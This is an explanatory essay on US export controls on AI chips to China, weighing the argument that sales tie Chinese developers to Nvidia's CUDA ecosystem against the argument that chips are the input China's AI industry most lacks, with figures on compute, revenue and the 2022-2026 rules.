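# Does Selling AI Chips to a Rival Strengthen or Weaken Its AI Development?

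## AI chips, the software around them and the rules on selling them to China

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's supply. Since October 2022, the US government has required licences for sales of the most powerful chips to China. It has tightened, loosened and again tightened those rules, and much of the argument over them is about whether a sale that gives a rival more computing power now can leave it weaker later.

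People who favour selling AI chips to China think it can weaken the country's AI development. They expect Chinese companies that build on US chips to go on needing them, and Chinese chipmakers to lose orders that would have paid for better products. People who favour restrictions answer that chips are what China's AI industry most lacks, so selling them relieves the shortage. A third group would sell limited numbers of older chips.

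Nvidia's position draws on both sides of the debate. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States does best when the whole world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and also that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than anyone else. These aims can conflict while chips are scarce, because each chip sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, the government rules that forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) described the danger that worries opponents of sales, which is that a rival can use large amounts of compute (computing power available for AI) to train and run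 models that help it develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

### What the chips do, and why their number matters

An AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer passes examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words or images. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the computer runs a user's request through the model once for each word or word fragment of the answer.

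Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia first sold for video games, applies one instruction to many numbers at once. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits designed only for multiplying grids. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third in a single tick of the chip's clock, or 64 multiply-and-add steps.

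A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and memory has improved more slowly than processing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured Nvidia's best data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. The size and speed of the memory beside the processor doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. This makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor, important, especially for inference, where the chip has to read the model's weights again for each fragment of the answer.

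Large models' computing needs are growing faster than chips are improving. Those needs double every six to ten months, according to research that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, or grow by a factor of 2.3 to 4 each year. The arithmetic speed of the best chip grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Developers have to cover the difference, a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.5 each year, by using more chips or running them for longer. Compute is therefore a count of chips weighted by how much work each can do, and a rule that limits only the quality of exported chips still leaves buyers considerable room to add compute by buying more of them.

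Buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but chip quality still matters because the extra chips need more electricity, floor space and cabling. A training job spread over more chips also loses more time to breakdowns and to moving data between them.

The compute ratio, one country's total AI compute divided by the other's, is the useful measure for a contest between two countries. If there were no exports, the seller might have 10 units and the rival 2, a ratio of 5. If the seller's firms then export 1 unit made with spare capacity, the totals become 10 and 3, and the ratio falls to 3.3. If the factories are already at full capacity and a domestic customer would have bought that unit, the totals become 9 and 3, and the ratio falls to 3. In both cases the sale immediately narrows the gap, and only a later effect, on what the rival builds or how the seller uses the revenue,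 can widen it again.

### Who makes what

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. AMD, another US designer, sells the closest alternative to Nvidia's chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance without seriously threatening its dominance of the market.

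Chip factories, memory makers and the plants that package processors and memory together have all struggled to keep up with demand for AI, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The main Chinese counterparts are Huawei, the telecommunications company, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which manufactures them. SMIC lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits because the only commercial maker, ASML of the Netherlands, is not allowed to sell them to China. Domestic substitution, the replacement of imported chips with Chinese ones, requires a competitive design, a factory able to produce it in volume and a supply of high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of any one of them limits the number of finished chips.

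### CUDA

A chip needs software that translates a programmer's code into instructions it can run. Nvidia's is CUDA, a platform it launched in the mid-2000s and has extended ever since. CUDA includes a programming language close to C++, debugging tools, and libraries of routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for each generation of chip. One of these libraries, cuDNN, covers the standard operations of neural networks. Most AI developers don't use CUDA directly but write in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, which uses CUDA's libraries for the heavy arithmetic. Specialists who need more speed write CUDA code by hand. Nvidia builds CUDA only for its own chips, so a developer who switches to Huawei's has to use Huawei's platform, CANN. Code that stays within the framework may need little change, but hand-written CUDA code has to be rewritten and retested.

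CUDA has developed an ecosystem, the industry's term for the software, tools, skills, suppliers and customers that gather around one maker's chips. A user is locked in when switching to another supplier would cost more than the user would gain. Lock-in is a matter of degree and price, so a company that cannot justify the cost of switching while Nvidia's chips are on sale may find it well worth paying when they are not.

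### Two kinds of complementary investment

Buyers of AI chips also have to spend on much else. The International Energy Agency put the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, ABC News reports. That money went on storage, networking and cooling as well as chips. Economists call this additional spending complementary investment, meaning that its value depends on having the chips. For example, a data centre is of little use without processors, as is an engineer's skill in tuning code for GPUs.

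Some complementary investment is useful only with one maker's chips. Examples are hand-written CUDA code and the habits engineers have formed over ten years of working with Nvidia's hardware. The case for selling relies on this maker-specific investment. The more of it Chinese companies build up, the more they lose by leaving Nvidia, and the fewer customers Huawei can win with chips of a given quality.

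Other complementary investment works with any chips. This includes power stations, grid connections and, with some refitting, the buildings. Engineers can also convert a trained model, which is a file of weights, to run on another maker's hardware. The customers and revenue a company has gained with that model do not depend on whose chips run it. Advocates of restriction worry about this general investment because imported chips make it worthwhile and it keeps its value after home-made chips have replaced them.

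Many items fall between the two. For example, a researcher who learns to keep ten thousand chips busy on one training job learns some things about Nvidia's networking equipment but much more about training.

A sale produces both sorts of investment, so its effect depends on their relative size and on what happens to the rival's own chipmakers. In an invented example, a country imports chips worth 100 units of compute, and five years later wear and obsolescence have left 20 units in useful service. If the imports took orders from domestic chipmakers and left the stock of home-made chips 30 units smaller than it would have been, the country has 10 units less than if it had imported nothing. If that stock is only 5 units smaller, the country has 15 units more. In both cases it has had the use of the imports for five years, and it still has the power supply, models and customers that came with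 them. The sale has weakened the country only if the loss of home-made chips and the disadvantages of being tied to a foreign supplier outweigh all these benefits.

### The US rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Biden administration introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, so they affected both China's purchases and its own chip industry. The original limits applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by basing the limits on processing performance, regardless of link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, with much less arithmetic power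 but ample memory.

The 2023 revision also required exporters, from 17 November of that year, to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the receiving office was in another country. The bureau restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), apparently because it thought some sellers had missed it.

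US policy changed repeatedly in 2025. In January, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In July it told Nvidia that H20 sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

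A larger change followed President Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in October 2025. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that remained off limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change could cut the performance gap between the best controlled chip and the best chip open to Chinese buyers from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

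All these rules governed where a chip went, so Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, but the administration acted first, with an interim final rule (one that takes effect immediately while the public can still comment) that came into force on 19 November 2026.

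Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them, far fewer than the developers of leading models use for training. Splitting the work among linked data centres does not avoid the limit, and a centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027,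 to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship to their own data centres in those countries if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also narrows the ways foreign factories can show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer falls below the control limits, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

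The argument about investment applies only partly to rented chips. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia still writes CUDA code, but the power lines and buildings stay in Malaysia. In that one respect, renting looks better than selling if the aim is to build dependence on Nvidia while leaving little behind in China. However, the company still takes home the model it has trained, which is what the bureau set out to prevent.

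On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. Those sales made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress did not explain the halt or call it permanent; Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the announcement, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

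On 30 November Nvidia said that it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide and that it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. It will also require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify where their chips are and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Any count of China's compute based only on licensed sales will therefore be too low.

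## The case for selling: keeping the rival on the seller's technology

In July 2025, as the Trump administration prepared to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that month that a ban would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market. A Chinese company that buys Nvidia's chips both trains its engineers on Nvidia's CUDA software and takes a potential order away from Huawei.

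Huang has made this argument more often and in more detail than anyone else. Nvidia profits from every chip it sells to China, so his figures should be checked, but that doesn't affect whether his reasoning is sound. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reached much the same conclusion in *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). He would let Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not their best.

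### How one sale leads to the next

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (May 2025), Huang described how chip sales and software development reinforce each other. As more people use chips of one design, more developers write software for it. That software makes the chips more useful, so the maker sells more of them and attracts more developers.

The process starts with the installed base, the stock of chips already in use. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use and that every cloud company has them. Developers want their code to run in as many places as possible, so a start-up that doesn't yet know which cloud company it will rent from is safest writing for the most common chip.

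Heavy use also makes the software more reliable. Developers who report faults in CUDA spare later users the same trouble, and Huang told Patel that programmers who hit a problem on CUDA can usually assume the mistake is in their own code. Developers will trust a newer platform that much only after customers have put up with its faults for a while. When Huawei loses an order from a demanding customer to Nvidia, it therefore loses both the revenue and the fault reports that would have helped improve its software.

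Developers also fit their models to the chips they have, for example by choosing a number format the chips handle quickly and dividing the work to suit the chips' memory and the links between them. Many Chinese companies publish open models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a model is easiest to run on the kind of chip its developers used, so a buyer in Brazil or Kenya who wants to run it may buy that kind too. A chip sale in China can therefore lead to another sale elsewhere.

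Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, a newsletter article that builds the best case for selling before rejecting it, describes how sales also deprive Chinese chipmakers of revenue. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent want the best chips they can get. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they order from Huawei and smaller firms such as Cambricon and MetaX, which spend the revenue on research and factories and gradually catch up. If they can buy from Nvidia, it will "suck up all the financial oxygen".

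Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and agrees with Huang, would combine chip sales with tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, which he thinks is much easier to track than chips. That combination makes the case for selling stronger, because Huawei would have to compete with Nvidia for customers while its manufacturers lacked the machines to expand.

Each of these steps is plausible, and together they describe fairly well how Nvidia came to dominate its market. It is less clear how much difference further sales to China would make now. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 per cent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Even with a share that high, Nvidia kept Huawei's share small but did not stop it from developing its own chips. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019, when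 Nvidia could still sell its best products to most Chinese companies.

Sales since then have been too small to rebuild that position. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in the summer of 2026 under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), US licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these have to stay outside mainland China. Chips that ByteDance runs abroad give Chinese universities and start-ups less reason to learn Nvidia's platform than chips in mainland China would.

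The installed base also gives the largest buyers less reason to stay with Nvidia. Patel pointed out that five big cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue and have the resources to write their own low-level code. Huang replied that these companies rent most of the chips they buy to outside customers, and that tens of thousands of AI companies choose Nvidia because its chips are everywhere. Patel answered that a handful of leading AI developers rent most of those chips, and that they too can make other chips work.

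Huang said that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies so heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips because both companies invested huge sums in it early on, and it used their chips in return. He said Nvidia could not yet invest that much. If he is right, early funding outweighed the advantages of CUDA for one of the industry's most important customers. Huawei or the Chinese government could offer a promising Chinese developer the same deal.

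Nvidia's chips may help Chinese chipmakers directly. Nvidia's cuLitho software library uses GPUs to speed up the calculations needed to print circuit patterns on silicon. Culpium predicts that Chinese companies will use Nvidia's technology to design and manufacture the chips that replace it.

### Five layers

Huang describes AI as a cake with five layers and wants the United States to win every layer. At an event in December 2025, he compared the two countries layer by layer. The transcript is in *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

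| Layer | What it contains | Huang's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity supply | China has twice as much |
| Chips | Processors and the computers around them | The United States is generations ahead |
| Infrastructure | Land, buildings, finance and supporting software | China builds much faster |
| Models | Trained AI models of every kind | The best US models are about six months ahead, but China is well ahead in open models |
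| Applications | Uses in medicine, manufacturing, transport and so on | The Chinese public is far more optimistic about AI |

Huang objects that under export controls, the United States gives up the world's second-largest chip market so that its model developers can stay ahead. He asked why Patel was so fixated on models when applications matter most. He believes the country that adopts a technology first and most widely gains the most from it, as he thinks the United States did with electricity.

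This usefully corrects the view that the contest is between a few chatbots. But chips are an input to the layers above them. When Nvidia sells a chip to Alibaba, the United States gains at the chip layer, and China gains at the model and application layers because Alibaba can train a better model or serve more customers. Counting the layers separately hides this connection. Huang's ranking of the layers further weakens his argument, because a Chinese application is still Chinese when it runs on American chips. If applications matter most, it is hard to see why a gain in chips should make up for helping a rival with applications.

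To press the point, Patel cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. He asked how it would help the United States if a Chinese company used Nvidia's chips to build an equivalent first. Huang agreed that this would be bad and should not be allowed to happen. He proposed that American developers stay ahead with more and better chips, and that researchers in both countries agree on what AI should not do. He also said that withholding chips would not prevent China from training such a model, because it already had enough compute.

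Patel thought Huang could not consistently claim both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That reply is consistent, but it leaves out how much worse Huawei's chips are. If they are nearly as good as Nvidia's, selling Nvidia's adds little to China's AI development, but Nvidia will also struggle to keep its customers there. If Nvidia's are far better, they will win the market, but they will also give China much more computing power.

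If Nvidia's advantage lay mainly in its software, a chip with modest computing power could still tie developers to CUDA, and selling it would do less harm to the seller's country than selling a more powerful one. Huang moved towards this position later in the interview, when he said that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips because they are easier to program. His case is therefore more persuasive for a chip like the H20 than for Nvidia's newest products.

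### DeepSeek and buyers in other countries

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose open model shook US stock markets in January 2025. Huang told Patel that a DeepSeek model coming out first on Huawei's hardware would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

Huang was worried that DeepSeek's engineers would fit the model to Huawei's chips before releasing it, so that other companies would have to do extra work to run it well on Nvidia's. One such model would hardly matter, but China publishes more open models than any other country. If most of them worked best on Huawei's chips, a data centre in the Middle East or Africa would have a reason to buy those chips. Huang fears that AI will split into open models that run on Chinese technology and closed ones that run on American technology. He expects China's standards to spread faster because anyone can use the open models.

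Patel objected that open models can run on any company's chips, and that American developers already move their models between several kinds. Huang replied that moving a model takes a lot of work and gives worse results. But openness helps Nvidia, because its engineers can download the weights of a popular Chinese model and could adapt it to Nvidia's chips soon after its release. Huang said that optimising a customer's software often makes a model run two or three times as fast. Engineers who can do that for an American developer can presumably do much of it for a DeepSeek model too. A release on Huawei's chips first would put Nvidia behind at first, but only a long run of such releases would begin to change what buyers expect.

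Huawei would also need chips good enough to sell abroad. It can win orders in China because Nvidia is absent, but in Indonesia or Saudi Arabia it has to compete with Nvidia's latest products, where US licences allow them. Patel doubted that it could compete, since Nvidia will move to much more advanced manufacturing while Chinese factories remain several generations behind. Huang answered that manufacturing explains little of the progress in AI chips. By his figures, better transistors account for a 75 per cent improvement between Hopper and Blackwell, while the whole system improved fiftyfold. The remaining factor of almost 30 came from chip design, networking and software, where Huawei has able engineers and faces fewer restrictions.

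That answer shows how Huawei might catch up, but also how hard that would be, because Nvidia made those gains itself in about three years. Villasenor argues that other countries will keep choosing American chips as long as they remain clearly better. He thinks the danger begins when Huawei's are almost as good.

At that point, he argues, Huawei's other products would give it the deciding advantage. The company sells huge numbers of phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and future AI systems will divide their work between such devices and data centres. Customers who already own Huawei devices might then prefer Huawei data centres as well. This is the most speculative part of the case. A phone reaches today's chatbots over the internet, and its owner doesn't know or care whose chips run them. Villasenor's prediction depends on devices and data centres working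 better together in future when the same company makes both.

Huang's favourite precedent is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. At CSIS he said American policy had isolated Huawei in China, where it had a billion phone users to itself. Huawei grew on their business and then exported its equipment to the many countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. He told Patel that policies like export controls had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world.

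The dates do not support that last claim. Lucent, the main American maker of telephone network equipment, merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its mobile network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. The United States did not place Huawei under broad export restrictions until 2019. The 5G case does show that a Chinese company with a large home market can become a leading exporter, and that governments find its equipment hard to remove once they have installed it. Both are good reasons to worry about Huawei's AI chips, but neither shows whether selling Nvidia's chips in China would prevent the same outcome.

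### Paying for research

Huang also argued at CSIS that worldwide sales fund Nvidia's research, which keeps the American technology industry strong enough to help pay for the armed forces. He had told Stratechery that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. By his account, the halt to H20 sales in April 2025 had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and give up $15 billion in sales, which would have brought the US government about $3 billion in taxes.

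This argument is economically sound because designing a chip costs the same whether Nvidia sells one million or two million, so a larger market can support more research. A company that lost a quarter of its customers might have to cut its research budget or raise its prices.

Nvidia did lose roughly that much. Its annual report put China, including Hong Kong, at 26 per cent of revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2022, the last before the controls. That figure covers all its products, including chips for video games. By August 2026 Nvidia was selling the H200 in China again, but those sales made up less than 1 per cent of revenue, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Hopper sales there then rose to about 2 per cent of revenue before Nvidia stopped the shipments. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*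 that the company's next forecast included no data-centre revenue from China.

Over the same period Nvidia grew faster than almost any large company in history. Its revenue was $26.9 billion in that financial year and more than four times as much in the quarter to October 2026 alone, when it was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier. Nvidia therefore did not need Chinese customers to expand, though it would presumably have earned more without the controls.

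Nvidia is also not short of money for research. It reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the quarter, after operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which cover research, sales and administration. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses.

If Nvidia won the entire $50 billion Chinese market that Huang described and kept its present gross margin of about 75 per cent, it would have roughly $37 billion a year more to spend. That would cover about a year's operating expenses at the current rate, but Nvidia already makes twice that sum in operating profit every quarter. Since it chooses to give so much cash to its shareholders, it would probably do the same with most of the extra.

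Shortages weaken the argument further. Huang told Patel that Nvidia did not have enough GPUs to meet demand. When customers are waiting, Nvidia can often sell someone else a chip that it cannot sell in China, or use the factory capacity and memory for a different chip. Losing the Chinese order then costs Nvidia little or no revenue.

Nvidia is an unusual company, and the controls might have hurt others more. But a CSIS study of about thirty semiconductor firms found no harm to innovation. The study could cover only the early years of the controls, and the effects of cancelled research may take several years to appear. The AI boom could also have hidden losses that would show in a weaker market. Even so, people who say the controls are depriving American research of funding have yet to produce evidence.

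Sales revenue probably matters much more to Chinese chipmakers than to Nvidia, because they earn less and have more catching up to do. Losing $10 billion of orders could slow Huawei down even if gaining them made no difference to Nvidia. Beijing can replace some of that revenue with subsidies, and Culpium estimates that it has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on semiconductors over the past quarter-century. But subsidies are a poorer substitute for demanding customers, who find the faults in a new chip. The best financial argument for selling is therefore that it takes business away from Huawei, which holds only if Huawei could have filled the orders.

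### Dependence as leverage

If Chinese companies build their AI systems on CUDA, the US government could threaten to cut them off. Culpium gives this as a reason to sell and suggests the threat alone might make Beijing more cooperative.

The threat of a cut-off gives the seller leverage, mostly over China's future growth. Chips already in China would keep working with their installed software, but their owners would lose access to new chips, official repairs and software updates. Because the computing needs of large models double in less than a year, a company that could not expand would soon fall behind its competitors.

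The more Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, the more powerful the threat of a cut-off becomes, but the more reason they also have to prepare for one. Suppose a sudden cut-off would cost a company $100 million, and it could avoid the loss by spending $20 million now to make its software work on Huawei's chips. Preparing is worthwhile if the company puts the chance of a cut-off above 20 per cent. If it depended on Nvidia more heavily, so that the loss would be $200 million but preparing would still cost $20 million, preparing would be worthwhile at any chance above 10 per cent.

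If Washington carries out its threat to cut off the supply, Chinese companies will have to take on the expense of switching, and afterwards they have little reason to return to a supplier that might cut them off again. The US government can therefore use this leverage fully only once. Even a threat it withdraws will make customers see more risk in relying on American chips. Ma notes that after the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and then allowed them again, Chinese regulators reportedly told companies not to buy the chips Nvidia had designed to meet American rules. Beijing had other motives too, but the episode gave it a good argument against depending on those chips.

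China has used the same kind of power over the United States. In October 2025 it strictly limited exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics and get mostly from China. Trump answered with an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and Ma reported that officials were about to resume talks. Restricting supply can evidently get a rival's attention, but it also gives every customer a reason to look for another source.

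Restrictions also provide leverage, because a government that withholds chips can offer to release them in return for something it wants. Culpium described Trump's approval of H200 sales as partly a gesture made in the hope of a deal with Beijing. To gain leverage from selling, Washington would have to keep supplies steady for years and threaten to cut them off only in a serious crisis. But in 2025 it blocked H20 sales in April, said in July that it would allow them again, and granted licences in August.

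## The case for restricting: chips as the input the rival lacks

Opponents of sales care more about how many chips China has than about whose chips they are. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, writes that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. He argues that the American lead in AI rests entirely on computing power. If he is right, selling advanced chips to China gives up the only advantage the United States has in AI.

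People on both sides of American politics hold this view. When President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" (Phillips-Robins, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, 2025). Two months earlier, Smith and Burack of the conservative Heritage Foundation had argued in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (2025) that the United States should be cutting China's access to American computing, not widening it.

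*Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, disputes the claim that selling chips makes the buyer dependent on the seller. It argues that an AI chip is more like a generator than a utility's electricity supply. A utility controls the supply every day and can raise the price or cut customers off, but a generator's maker has no control over what the buyer powers with it once it is running, and the buyer can later replace it with another make.

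### Idle power and missing chips

A data centre needs chips, electricity, a cooled building and engineers to train or run models, and whichever is scarcest limits its output. Suppose a country has enough power to run 100 units of compute but chips for only 20. It can run only 20 units, so four-fifths of that power has no use in AI. More power would not raise its output, but chips for 10 more units would raise it by half, to 30.

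The country gains a lot from those ten units because it has already paid for everything else they need. The chips also make further investment worthwhile. If the country has fitted out halls for only 20 units, companies have no reason to fit out more without chips to put in them. Once ten more units are on order, it pays to fit out halls for them and hire staff to run those halls. The halls and staff are the general complementary investment that outlasts the imported chips.

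McGuire finds signs of this in company accounts. In late 2025 American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027 because Chinese spending would hardly grow. He gives the chip shortage as the main reason. He is probably right, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. Chips are the largest cost of an AI data centre, so companies that cannot buy them will spend less whether or not they are also holding back on power and buildings.

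China seems to have the other inputs. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) describes a plan to connect data centres to wind and solar power, apparently to use up a surplus. Huang himself has said that a data centre takes about three years to build in the United States, while the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend" (Paoli, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*, 2025).

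McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in a year under these conditions, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each would have 750,000. Each could then build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest operating in December 2025. Actual sales have been far smaller. By November 2026 several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne.

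A buyer with spare power and floor space can make up for the H200's age by buying more of them. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster with H200s for about 50 per cent more. At the time, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that partly favoured the decision to allow H200 sales, objected that the chip is a generation old. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) concluded that selling it would not squander the American lead.

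### Can power make up for weaker chips?

Huang uses the same facts to argue against restrictions. He told Patel that "when you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips." Older chips need more electricity for the same work, which matters greatly to an American company short of power but very little to a Chinese company that has enough. He argues that China could therefore link four or ten times as many domestic chips and get the same result.

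Suppose the country in the example can also make its own chips, and that these need four times as much power per unit of compute as imported ones. The value of ten more units of imported chips then depends on how many chips the country can make.

| Home-made chips available | Output before | Output with ten more units of imports | Increase | Gain from ten more units of power instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
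| None | 20 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| Enough for 10 units of compute | 30 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| As many as the power can run | 40 | 47.5 | 19% | 2.5 |

In the last row, the 20 units of imported chips use 20 units of power, and the remaining 80 run home-made chips that supply another 20 units of compute. Power does substitute for chips here, as Huang says, but ten units of imported chips still add 7.5 units of compute because they do the same work as home-made chips with less electricity. In the middle row, the country runs out of home-made chips long before it runs out of power, so every imported chip adds its full compute.

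Abundant power therefore helps China only as far as its factories can supply chips to use it, and people disagree about how many they can supply. Huang told Patel that Huawei already ships "millions" of chips and has plenty of memory for them. McGuire and the Institute for Progress think Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

Beijing has tried to compensate for lower-quality chips by subsidising electricity. In November 2025 it began paying up to half the electricity bills of data centres that use Chinese chips, according to *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian defence think tank. The subsidy offsets the cost of the extra electricity those chips need, but it does not increase the number of chips.

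In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) asked why anyone pays Nvidia's prices if large numbers of old chips do as well as new ones. Huang has a partial answer, since American companies are short of power and will pay for efficiency. That doesn't explain why Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips too, unless they want them mainly for the software.

### The empty data centres

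During the same exchange, Huang said that China has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered", which he meant as proof that China could expand whenever it liked. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, asked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* why they are empty if China has so many chips. A building with power and no processors is what the first example predicts. Patel likewise concluded in the interview that the more spare energy China has, the more each chip sold to it will add to its compute.

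The reports of idle data centres do not fit that reading well. In early 2025, Chinese news outlets said that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources were unused, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). These were largely centres that had chips but could not find customers for them. A source told Caiwei Chen, an MIT Technology Review journalist who investigated the building boom at the time, that everyone seemed to be selling chips and few people were buying, as TechSpot recounted.

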